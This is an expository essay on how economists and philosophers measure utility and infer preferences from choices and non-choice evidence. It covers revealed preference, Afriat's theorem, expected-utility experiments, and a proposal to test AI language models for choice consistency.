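# Measuring utility and inferring preferences without offering choices

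## Utility, preference and the limits of offering a choice

Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent favours an outcome. Economists use it to explain what people buy, philosophers to work out what a rational person should do, and computer scientists to set goals for machines. Nobody can observe it directly. In *Measuring Utility*, Moscati traces a long dispute among economists to that fact. Some wanted to drop utility and work only with choices, while others devised ways of measuring it that rest on contested assumptions. The usual method is to offer an agent options and see which it takes, but sometimes the agent cannot choose or the measurer cannot make the offer.

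*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 70-year-old man with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. His doctors could give him antibiotics. The question of whether he would want them seems to have an answer, since he presumably had views about illness and dependence while he could still form them. Most US states direct the doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who must make the decision he would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on medical ethics, calls this the counterfactual question: what would the patient have decided in these circumstances if he still had the capacity to decide?

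No one can check the surrogate's answer, for reasons that Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. There may be no record of what the man thought. He cannot confirm the answer now, and if he dies untreated he never will. Even if he recovers, what he tells his doctors may differ from what he would have told them before he fell ill.

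Researchers cannot learn what patients want once they have lost the capacity to decide, so they study patients who can still answer. They ask these patients which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues report that across 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates guessed right about 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule that ignores everything personal about the patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison (probably the easier ones), the rule was right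 in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. So knowing the patient gave the surrogates no visible advantage over knowing what most Americans want. All these percentages measure agreement with answers about an imagined situation, not with what patients want after they lose capacity.

### Preferences and the numbers attached to them

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, whether or not the agent is ever offered a choice between them. The man with pneumonia can have a preference on this definition, though some economists tie preference more closely to choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, uses the example of preferring peace in Syria to being able to play the piano to show that we rank outcomes we are unlikely ever to choose between.

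A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk. One utility function could assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to milk, while another could assign 100, 0 and -8. Both put the drinks in the right order, so neither is more correct than the other if utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters.

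Cardinal utility carries more: the sizes of the gaps mean something too. On the first list coffee sits exactly halfway between milk and tea. On the second it sits close to milk and a long way below tea. The difference starts to matter as soon as chance comes in. Imagine a coin toss that gets you tea on heads and milk on tails, with a sure cup of coffee as the alternative. The first list gives the toss an average utility of 2, the same as coffee. The second gives it 46, against 0 for coffee. Anyone who wants to say that a rational agent picks the option with the highest average utility therefore needs to know which list describes you, and your ranking of the three drinks cannot settle it. (Your attitude to gambles can, under assumptions that need a discussion of their own.)

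Even a cardinal scale leaves two things open, its zero and its unit. Temperature is the standard comparison. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68 Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature "twice" the first, but the two scales never disagree about which of two days was warmer, or about which of two rises in temperature was larger. Utility works the same way. Take any utility function u and build a new one, v, by multiplying by a positive number a and adding a constant b:

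v(x) = a · u(x) + b

If u(x) is greater than u(y), then v(x) is greater than v(y), so the order survives. The gap v(x) - v(y) equals a times the old gap, because b cancels. All gaps grow or shrink by the same factor, and their relative sizes stay put. For a gamble that yields x with probability p and y otherwise, the new average is a times the old average, plus b, so the ranking of gambles survives as well. Multiply the first list by 10 and add 5, and the drinks score 35, 25 and 15. Coffee is still halfway. Tea used to have three times the utility of milk and now has a little over twice, but that ratio never described anything about you. (The multiplier has to be positive: a negative one would turn the ranking upside down, and zero would erase it.)

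The freedom to choose the unit of a utility scale is harmless when describing one person's preferences, but it causes a problem when adding utilities across people. Suppose Ann's utilities are 3 for tea and 2 for coffee, Ben's are 30 and 20, and there is one cup of each to share out. Total utility is 32 if Ben gets the tea and 23 if Ann does, so Ben should apparently have it. If we divide all of Ben's numbers by 100, they represent his preferences exactly as well as before, but the totals become 2.3 if Ben gets the tea and 3.2 if Ann does. The change of unit alone has reversed the recommendation. Adding utilities across people therefore requires a further assumption about how one person's unit relates to another's, and no amount of data on each person's separate ranking can supply it.

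### From pleasure to choice

Early writers on utility thought they were measuring a feeling. In the late eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, proposed adding up pleasures according to their intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time and other properties. A century later the economist Edgeworth, in *Mathematical psychics* (1881), imagined a hedonimeter, "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure". The area under its curve between two moments would be the person's happiness over that period, and Edgeworth allowed for random error in the readings. According to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, he expected advances in "physio-psychology" to make such a device possible. None appeared, and by the 1890s economists were openly embarrassed that utility had no unit. Moscati (2005), in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*,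 describes two approaches that Vilfredo Pareto tried after 1900. He tried keeping utility as a mere index of rank, and he tried building the theory of demand on observable choices without utility. Pareto did not quite manage either. He went on using the idea that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, which compares differences in utility and so has no meaning on an ordinal scale. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained in the journal *Economica* that even the most modern theory still carried traces of utility, a concept that, once discredited as psychology, could explain behaviour only circularly. He started instead from a consistency condition on what people buy. By 1950, as Moscati recounts, he and Hendrik Houthakker had shown that suitable consistency conditions restrict demand in exactly the same way as maximising an ordinal utility function.

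Economists could thus go on writing down utility functions while claiming to talk only about choice. But Moscati notes that some neuroeconomists now hold that the firing rate of a particular population of neurons measures utility in the strong sense that Edgeworth's generation had in mind. In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) return to measuring pleasure itself, with a mathematical construction that uses lengths of time where the modern theory of gambles uses probabilities.

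### When choices are noisy

Everything so far treats you as someone who always takes tea over coffee. Real people waver. A random utility model allows for this: choices are noisy, and the better option wins more often as the utility gap grows. The most common version is logistic. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(y) - u(x)))

where exp is the exponential function. Put in the first list of numbers, tea 3 and coffee 2. The exponent is 2 - 3 = -1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73. You should take tea on roughly 73 mornings out of 100. Against milk, where the gap is 2, tea wins about 88% of the time. With a gap of zero the formula gives one half.

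You can derive this formula by assuming that on each occasion independent random disturbances raise or lower the utility of each option, and that you choose the option whose utility is then higher. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. Other distributions give slightly different formulas.

The model can also be inverted to infer utilities from choice frequencies. If you choose tea over coffee with probability p, tea's utility exceeds coffee's by the natural logarithm of p / (1 - p). A frequency of 73% gives a gap of about 1. Repeated choices thus seem to measure cardinal utility without gambles.

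Choice frequencies reveal the size of utility gaps only because the model assumes something about the noise. Adding a constant to every utility still changes nothing, since it cancels in the exponent, but multiplying every utility by a constant does change the predictions. If the gap between tea and coffee grows from 1 to 10, the formula predicts that you will choose coffee less than once in 20,000 mornings. The unit of utility is therefore set by how erratic your choices are, with a gap of 1 meaning that you choose the preferred drink 73% of the time. Someone who picks tea on 73 mornings out of 100 may care a little about tea and choose carefully, or care a great deal and choose half asleep, and the frequencies would be identical. Nor can the model compare the strength of Ann's and Ben's preferences, because a steadier chooser will appear to have larger gaps whether or not he feels more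 strongly. The method also needs repeated choices, or at least a stock of similar decisions by the same person, which a decision about life-saving treatment rarely provides.

### Policies and rewards

Computer scientists who study agents acting over time use the term "policy" for a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, such as "make tea if there is any, otherwise make coffee." A reward function gives the utility of each situation or action at each step. In the simplest models, the value of a course of action is the sum of its rewards.

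A coffee-fetching robot receives a reward of -1 for each minute of travel, 10 for delivering a cup from a good café four minutes away, and 5 for delivering one from a machine one minute away. The café trip totals 6 and the machine trip 4, so the best policy is to go to the café. Adding a constant to the total of every trip doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a constant to the reward at every step can, because it is added more times on longer trips. If 1 is subtracted from the reward at each step, including the delivery, the café trip totals 1 and the machine trip 2, so the best policy is to go to the machine.

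An observer sees parts of an agent's policy but never its reward function. Inferring the reward from the policy is the same problem as inferring utility from choice, except that the choices are spread out over time.

### Where the evidence comes from

The difficulty of that problem depends a good deal on who set up the situation. In an arranged choice, the measurer picks the options, such as two drinks or two gambles, and records which one the agent takes. The measurer therefore knows what was on offer and can try other pairs later. But as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, an agent gains information when it learns that it faces a choice, and this may change how it ranks the options.

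An unprompted choice is one that nobody staged, such as a commuter taking the long road home or a shopper putting coffee in the basket. The stakes are real and the measurer has not interfered, but the measurer has to guess what the alternatives were. The commuter may like the view, or she may never have heard of the short road. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from what an agent actually chose among available options, whether or not the choice was staged.

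In some cases, like that of the man with pneumonia, no choice is observed. The only evidence available is then non-choice evidence, meaning data that bear on a preference but are not a selection from a set of options. This could be a remark the man once made to his daughter or, in other cases, a happiness rating, a pattern of brain activity, or the state of a room that someone has just left. Stated preferences, which agents report themselves, also count as non-choice evidence. This is true even when the report answers a hypothetical choice, because the agent only gives an answer and receives none of the outcomes. These signals have no built-in utility scale, so researchers often supply one by calibration against choice, which means fitting the signal to known choices so that it can predict others.

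One episode can yield both choice and non-choice evidence. If someone hesitates for four seconds and then takes the tea, we can record the choice of tea and, as non-choice evidence, the length of the hesitation.

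## What choices establish about utility

In 1938, Samuelson started from a consistency condition now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, she does not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A.

Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves of bread cost 2, and she buys one apple and four loaves. Call this bundle A, or (1,4). It costs 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. A week later the prices have swapped, so that apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and she buys four apples and one loaf. This is bundle B, or (4,1), and it also costs 9. But B would have cost only 6 in the week she bought A, and A would have cost only 6 in the week she bought B. Both times she could have had the other bundle and kept 3 in her purse. (Both times, oddly, she loaded up on whichever food was dearer.)

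No utility function fits these purchases if she prefers more food to less. In the week she bought A, she could have bought B and spent the remaining 3 on three more apples. She chose A, so A has at least as much utility as B with three extra apples, and therefore more than B alone. By the same reasoning, her purchase in the other week means that B has more utility than A. Without the assumption that she prefers more food, she could be indifferent between all bundles. Anything she bought would then maximise her utility, and no record of purchases could count against the theory.

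Checking pairs is not always enough. In the next example, the shopper buys apples, loaves and cheeses over three weeks and spends 5 each week.

| Week | Price of an apple, a loaf, a cheese | Purchase | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 2 | X = (2,1,0) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | Y = (0,2,1) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | Z = (1,0,2) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The shopper bought X when she could have afforded Y, but she could not afford X when she bought Y, so those two choices are consistent, and so are the other two pairs. Together, though, her purchases place X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, and no ranking can do that. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a working paper by an MIT economist, states it roughly as follows: if a shopper's purchases place one bundle above another, directly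 or through a chain, she never buys the lower one when the higher one would have cost strictly less than she spent. The word "strictly" allows for indifference, so someone who buys tea one day and coffee the next, at the same price, does not violate GARP.

### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there is a utility function that every one of those purchases maximises within its budget. This leaves aside functions on which the shopper can be completely satisfied, such as one that rates every option equally.

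The theorem also gives a way of finding the function. Attach to each purchase t a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which stands for what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper that week. Then look for values that satisfy, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u(s) - u(t) ≤ λ(t) · (cost of bundle s at week t's prices - cost of bundle t at week t's prices)

So a bundle that was 3 cheaper than the one she bought must be worse by at least 3λ. For the apples and loaves, this means that u(B) - u(A) ≤ -3λ(A) and u(A) - u(B) ≤ -3λ(B). Adding these gives 0 ≤ -3(λ(A) + λ(B)). The right side is negative, so no values satisfy both inequalities.

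Suppose the shopper now behaves more sensibly, buying A when loaves are cheap and B when apples are cheap. Each bundle costs her 6, and the other would have cost 9. The inequalities then require only that the gap between u(A) and u(B) be no more than 3λ in either direction. If both λs equal 1, her purchases fit utilities for A and B of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1. Her record passes the test, but she may prefer A, prefer B, or be indifferent. More purchases at other prices would narrow this down, but Afriat's theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits.

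The theorem also implies, as Andrews notes, that if any utility function fits the data (again leaving aside complete satisfaction), then a concave one does too. Roughly, a concave function is one on which each further unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before. Pareto could not give up that idea, but a finite record of ordinary purchases can never refute it and so can't really support it either.

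A shopper can also pass the GARP test because her budgets gave her no chance to fail it. If her income rises so fast that she could not have afforded any year's bundle in an earlier year, her purchases satisfy GARP whatever she buys.

### How inconsistent is inconsistent?

A set of purchases either passes or fails GARP, and one inconsistent purchase in fifty is enough to fail. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how close the purchases come to passing, the critical cost efficiency index. It shrinks each budget by a factor e between 0 and 1, so that buying A counts as evidence that the shopper likes A at least as much as B only if B would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. A smaller e means fewer comparisons and fewer contradictions. The index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain.

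A consistent shopper has an index of 1. For the apples and loaves, the contradiction lasts as long as 6 is less than 9e, which means e is above 2/3, so the index is 2/3. In the cheese example, each step of the circle compares 4 with 5, so the index is 4/5.

Economists usually read the index in terms of money: our shopper behaves as if she were wasting up to a third of her budget, since she spent 9 when 6 would have bought something that her other purchase showed to be at least as good. This reading assumes that her tastes didn't change. If she stopped liking bread between the two weeks, she wasted nothing. Andrews mentions that Federico Echenique, who works on revealed preference, has objected to common interpretations of the index, and adds a technical defect himself, which is that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose our shopper buys A when apples and loaves both cost 1,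 so that A and B cost 5 each, and later buys B at prices (2,1), when A would have been cheaper. These choices violate GARP. But if the budgets are reduced by any amount, the first purchase no longer shows that A is at least as good as B, so the violation disappears. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, because exact ties then have probability zero.

Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistency. At the original prices, he could buy B for 6 in the week the shopper pays 9 for A, buy A for 6 in the week she pays 9 for B, and sell her the bundle she wants each time. His profit would be 6, one third of the 18 she spends. Such "money pump" indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

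Andrews reports a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, divide budgets in problems about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. I would not read much into the last decimals, because the problems had two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and a richer set would give the model more chances to fail.

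### Utility from gambles

Purchases at known prices reveal, at best, the order in which a person ranks the options. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey saw that choices under uncertainty reveal more. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Ramsey's method derives an agent's beliefs and utilities together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles with known probabilities, which makes the derivation of utilities very short.

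Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which only fixes the zero and the unit. Take any outcome x in between, and offer the agent a choice between x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Vary p until the agent is indifferent. If the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability, then x and the gamble have the same expected utility:

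u(x) = p · u(best) + (1 - p) · u(worst) = p · 1 + (1 - p) · 0 = p

The utility of x is the probability at which the agent is indifferent.

This method shows which of the two lists of utilities for tea, coffee and milk describes you. On the first list (3, 2 and 1), you should be indifferent between a sure coffee and a gamble on tea or milk when the chance of tea is one half. On the second (100, 0 and -8), you should be indifferent when the chance is 8/108, or about 7%. The method also works for outcomes better than tea or worse than milk. For example, if you prefer champagne to tea, you might be indifferent between a sure tea and a gamble with a one in four chance of champagne and milk otherwise. On a scale where milk has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, a quarter of champagne's utility is then 1, so champagne has utility 4.

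Utilities inferred from some choices can also be used to predict others. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* illustrates a test of this kind that Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1948. Moscati sets the utility of $500 at 0 and of $1,000 at 1, and every losing gamble yields $500. A man is indifferent between $600 and a 60% chance of $1,000, so $600 has a utility of 0.6. He is also indifferent between $1,000 and a 20% chance of $10,000, so $10,000 has a utility of 5. He should then be indifferent between $600 and a 12% chance of $10,000, a pair he has not yet been asked about, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. If he is not, he does not maximise expected utility.

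All this assumes that people rank gambles by expected utility, which looks circular as a reply to economists who thought numerical utility made no sense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that measuring anything unobservable requires some assumption about how it relates to what we can observe, and that this assumption can turn out false. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly what an agent's preferences have to be like for the method to succeed:

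- Completeness: the agent can compare any two outcomes or gambles, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk, some gamble between tea and milk is better than coffee and some other one is worse. Someone with a milk allergy who would not risk milk at any odds violates this, and the method finds no number for coffee.
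- Independence: if you like tea at least as much as coffee, you like a coin toss between tea and cake at least as much as one between coffee and cake. The same holds for any other probability and any other prize in place of the cake.
- Reduction: only the final chances matter, so a gamble whose prize is another gamble is as good as a single gamble with the same overall odds.

A utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles in the agent's order of preference exists if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. This method finds that function, which is unique except for its zero and unit. In practice, the measurer also has to assume that the agent believes the stated probabilities and gets no thrill or discomfort from gambling itself.

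Even then, what the number measures is open to dispute. Suppose two people are indifferent between a sure coffee and a gamble with a 90% chance of tea and a 10% chance of milk. One enjoys coffee nearly as much as tea. The other hates taking chances, and would enjoy coffee exactly halfway between milk and tea if Edgeworth's hedonimeter could measure it. Both get a utility of 0.9 for coffee. An economist who only wants to predict their choices doesn't need to distinguish them. But anyone who wants utility to measure strength of feeling must also assume that the function representing an agent's choices is the agent's true utility function, which the theorem does not establish.

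### Mosteller and Nogee's dice game

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) was the first published attempt to derive such a scale from people's actual decisions. The experiment ran from February to May 1949. Moscati lists ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen as subjects, while *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) counts fourteen who finished, nine of them students.

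Each subject received a dollar at the start of a session and used it to play a form of poker dice. The experimenters showed a card with a hand of five numbers, such as 66431, and an amount of money from 2.5 cents to $5.07. The subject, who knew the odds, could pass and neither win nor lose anything, or he could roll five dice. If he rolled, he won the amount on the card if he beat the hand and lost 5 cents if he did not. The experimenters kept the odds fixed for each hand and varied the prize because they thought people understand money better than probabilities.

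Moscati explains that they set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at -1. If a subject is indifferent between playing and passing when the prize is M and the chance of winning is p, then

p · u(M) + (1 - p) · (-1) = 0, so u(M) = (1 - p) / p

The experimenters could thus use a hand that the player beats one time in three to look for the sum of money with a utility of 2. They used seven hands, from one that he beats two times in three to one that he beats about once in a hundred, to look for the sums with utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101.

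Indifference is hard to observe because a subject either plays or passes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also assumes that a person always answers the same question in the same way, and psychologists already knew that people don't. So Mosteller and Nogee borrowed a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone had used for comparing sensations. They repeated each offer many times and called a subject indifferent at the prize for which he played half the time. In the random utility model, the difference in utility between playing and passing is zero at that prize. *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) reproduces the graph for one subject facing the hand 55221. He nearly always passed when the prize was small, played more often as it grew, and nearly always played when it was large. The curve crosses one half at a little over 10 cents. A player beats that hand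 about one time in three, so 10 cents would have made the bet fair, and this subject wanted slightly better than fair odds.

The experimenters obtained at least part of a utility curve for nearly everyone. One man in the pilot study played so erratically that they could not derive a curve for him, and for two students in the main experiment they derived only a short stretch, because those students wanted bigger prizes on the long shots than the budget allowed. The students' curves tended to be concave, which is associated with caution, and the Guardsmen's convex, which is associated with a taste for risk. A Harvard Crimson story from the time, *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs*, quotes Mosteller saying that Guardsmen would play against bad odds "when the amount of money to be won gets interesting to them." The man who kept most carefully to the good bets won the least, which Mosteller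 attributed to the short run of play.

In the second half of the experiment they used the curves to predict decisions about more complicated bets, which showed two hands and paid according to whether the roll beat only the weaker one or both. They described the predictions as "not so good as might be hoped", though the general direction was right. They concluded that utility can be measured and that it is "not unreasonable" to think people maximise its expected value. Some behaviour fitted this idea badly. One subject rarely played against a particular hand, although he accepted the same or smaller prizes on a hand that was harder to beat, and he later explained that he felt the first hand was unlucky.

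Davidson and colleagues thought the experiment had not shown that its numbers form a cardinal scale. The equation assigns a number to every subject who has an indifference point, whether or not the gaps between his numbers mean anything. Showing that the gaps are meaningful requires using them to predict further choices and checking those predictions. Davidson and colleagues also pointed out that nearly every decision was between gambling and not gambling, so any pleasure in gambling would distort the results as much as possible. The method also assumes that subjects believe the official odds. One could equally assume that they value money in proportion to its amount and infer their beliefs from the same decisions.

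Their own experiment, run in 1954, had people choose between two gambles, used a single chance event whose subjective probability they had tested, and postponed all payments until the session was over. They looked for six amounts of money equally spaced in utility, from -5 to 5, and then checked whether other choices among those amounts agreed with the spacing, which they did for 15 of 19 subjects. For 12 of those 15, utility was not proportional to money. When the experimenters measured eight subjects again, seven gave substantially the same answers. This is better evidence for a cardinal scale than the dice game provided, though only for small sums. However, their method assumed that nobody changes his mind during a session, and on that point they judged Mosteller and Nogee's definition of indifference superior.

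Khaw and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the curves. Strictly, a person who maximises expected utility passes every time below his indifference point and plays every time above it, so no utility function by itself produces the gradual rise in the graph. They suggest that people form a noisy impression of the sums on offer, much as they do of brightness or weight, and that the best response to such noise can look like caution even in someone who only wants to make as much money as possible. In that case the bend in the curve belongs to perception and not to utility. They add an argument from Matthew Rabin about small stakes. Imagine someone who, however rich or poor he is, turns down an even chance of gaining 5.5 cents or losing 5. If his choices maximise a utility function of his total wealth, he must also turn down an even chance of losing 84 cents or gaining any sum you like.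 Hardly anyone is that timid, which makes it risky to extend a curve drawn from bets of a few cents to decisions about a house or a career. (Nobody knows what Mosteller and Nogee's subjects would have done with larger bets.)

### Consistency checks for AI models

Testing an axiom requires only the agent's own choices, so nobody has to know the right answers or ask people for their opinions. A language model can also answer thousands of made-up problems at low cost and without fatigue. Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate and train AI models. A tester invents prices and incomes, asks the model to divide each budget, and computes the efficiency index. The index's shortfall from 1 can serve as a score, or developers can add it to the quantity that training minimizes. The shopper with the apples and loaves would incur a penalty of 1/3.

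He describes two similar checks. The first tests whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent. Suppose the model gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance. Someone who bets half a dollar against each, at the model's own odds, makes 5 cents whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent, a result that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. The second check builds on a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Kota Saito. The model divides money among assets that pay out in different states of the world, and the check tests whether one set of beliefs and one concave utility function can account for all the allocations.

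These theorems are attractive because their conditions are both necessary and sufficient for rationality in a given sense. Testing for a few symptoms of irrationality may miss others, but if a model's answers meet the full condition, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational in that sense. The paper is a proposal and reports no trained model. Andrews would give the model one role per batch of questions, since a cautious pensioner and a fund manager need not invest alike, and would count inconsistent answers to reworded versions of a problem as a violation. The choice of axioms also matters, because full expected utility rules out a preference for known over unknown risks, which some people would want an AI system to have.

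Consistency also doesn't limit which goals a model pursues. A model that satisfies every axiom acts on some beliefs and some utility function, "but both could be terrible", as Andrews puts it. An assistant that spent a charity's entire budget on plaques with the donors' names, regardless of prices, would have an efficiency index of 1.

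## Why a choice can mislead, and preferences no choice could show

Mosteller and Nogee knew what their dice players were choosing between because they had put the hand and the prize on a card. Outside an experiment, the chooser may see the options differently from the observer. Suppose you like apples more than bananas, and someone offers you one of each. You take the banana because you mistakenly think the apple is wax. An observer who concludes that you prefer bananas will wrongly predict that you'll choose a banana when you can tell the apple is real.

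Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, uses the wax apple to illustrate an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, urged economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether, and Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends that verdict against later critics. The argument is short:

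1. What a person chooses depends on her preferences together with her beliefs about the options.
2. Different preferences, combined with different beliefs, can lead to the same choice.
3. So a choice shows what she prefers only to someone who already knows, or assumes, what she believes.

Hausman borrows a second case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly thinks it is closed, so he eats at Bella Napoli too.

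Schwarz replies that decision theory can already handle this. Following Savage, it can treat an option as a gamble that lists the option's outcome in each state of the world the agent thinks possible. Taking the apple brings an apple if it is real and a lump of wax if it is not. Suppose a real apple has a utility of 3 for you, a banana 1 and a wax apple 0. If you think the apple is real with probability p, taking it has an expected utility of 3p, so you take the banana whenever p is below one third. This also covers someone who only suspects that the apple is wax, a case that an all-or-nothing notion of belief handles badly.

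The reply shows that the theory accounts for beliefs, but we still can't infer your preference from your choice, since you may have taken the banana because you like bananas or because your probability p was low. Methods like Ramsey's, which derive beliefs and utilities together, need further assumptions, typically that a prize is worth the same to you whichever state brings it.

Schwarz has a further doubt about his own reply. To write down the gamble, an observer has to describe your act in a way that makes sense in every state you consider possible. Since one of those states has no apple in it, the observer can't use "taking an apple", but can use "taking the thing that looks like an apple". But you may also give some small probability to your arms having just become paralysed. You couldn't take anything in that state, so it is hard to find a description of the act that covers it.

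### The same fruit on a different menu

An agent's choices can mislead an observer even when the agent has no false beliefs. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend lets you pick one of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. Between a big apple and an orange, you take the big apple. Between the orange and a small apple, you take the orange. Between the two apples, you politely take the small one.

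If each choice reveals a preference between the fruits, you prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one. Yet your tastes never changed, and nobody would call your manners irrational. So what you choose from one menu may not show how you rank the same things on another.

The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more finely. Taking the big apple and leaving your friend the orange is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving her the small one. Once the description includes politeness, the preferences no longer form a circle. But an observer may not know which details the agent cares about. Suppose a woman at a market swaps some of her oranges for a packet of grapes, then a few minutes later gives another shopper grapes for oranges at the same rate. A bystander warns her that a clever trader could exploit such unstable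 tastes to take her whole grocery budget. She answers that she wants fruit that will keep for a week and trades away whatever will spoil sooner. Her trades contradict each other if the fruit is sorted by kind but are consistent if it is sorted by freshness, and the bystander can't use rules of consistency to decide which way to sort it.

Redescribing options in this way can make any pattern of choices consistent, and then a consistency test rules nothing out. The shopper who twice bought more of whichever food was more expensive violated GARP, but she is consistent if "four loaves when loaves are expensive" and "four loaves when loaves are cheap" count as different goods. Schwarz points out a second problem. If we describe an option as taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana, the same option never turns up in two different choices, so there is nothing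 to compare. Economists usually do the opposite and assume that people care only about the goods they end up with, which misdescribes anyone who cares about what is left for a friend. Schwarz knows of no good solution.

A redescription of a choice is better if it predicts other choices. If freshness explains the woman's choices, then tomorrow she should give up old oranges for fresh grapes and refuse the reverse. If she does not, the explanation is wrong. A description that includes every detail of one occasion predicts nothing about any other. An observer can therefore keep a consistency test meaningful by naming in advance a few features that the agent might care about. But the observer needs some basis for choosing those features, and a handful of choices will usually fit several different lists.

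### Rankings that no offer could test

Finer descriptions also create preferences that no choice could reveal. The philosopher John Broome made this point with a man called Maurice, whose case Mamou reconstructs. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He explains that staying at home is fine in itself, but that staying at home when he could have been up a mountain would make him look like a coward. So he distinguishes two outcomes, and ranks everything like this, from best to worst:

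home, having turned down Rome; Rome; mountaineering; home, having turned down mountaineering

There is no circle in this list. But it places "home, having turned down Rome" above mountaineering, and Maurice can never choose between those two. If mountaineering is on offer and he stays at home, he has turned down mountaineering. Broome calls preferences between things one could actually choose between practical preferences, which makes this one non-practical. He uses it against philosophers who think that reason demands only consistency:

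1. If reason demands only consistency, it cannot forbid Maurice to distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes.
2. Once he distinguishes them, transitivity no longer conflicts with any of his choices. It only requires him to rank certain pairs that he could never face.
3. So consistency allows, in Broome's words, "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever".

Broome's own solution is to restrict which outcomes count as different. In one version, two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This restores the force of the consistency test, but the tester now needs a view about what it is reasonable to care about, which no record of choices supplies.

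James Dreier, another philosopher, suggested asking Maurice about the impossible pair. If he ranks "home, having turned down Rome" above mountaineering, his explanation holds up. If he never noticed the circle, or does not care about it, he is irrational after all. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. She prefers the mountains to home whatever she has turned down, so she fails Dreier's test, although her choices look as reasonable as Maurice's.

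That is a fair objection to the test as a standard of rationality. It also shows how much their choices fail to reveal. Suppose a relative books a week for each of them without asking, so that neither turns anything down. On the most natural reading of their reasons, Maurice would be happiest at home and Mauricette in Rome. Because their choices are identical, the relative can learn what to book only from the reasons they give.

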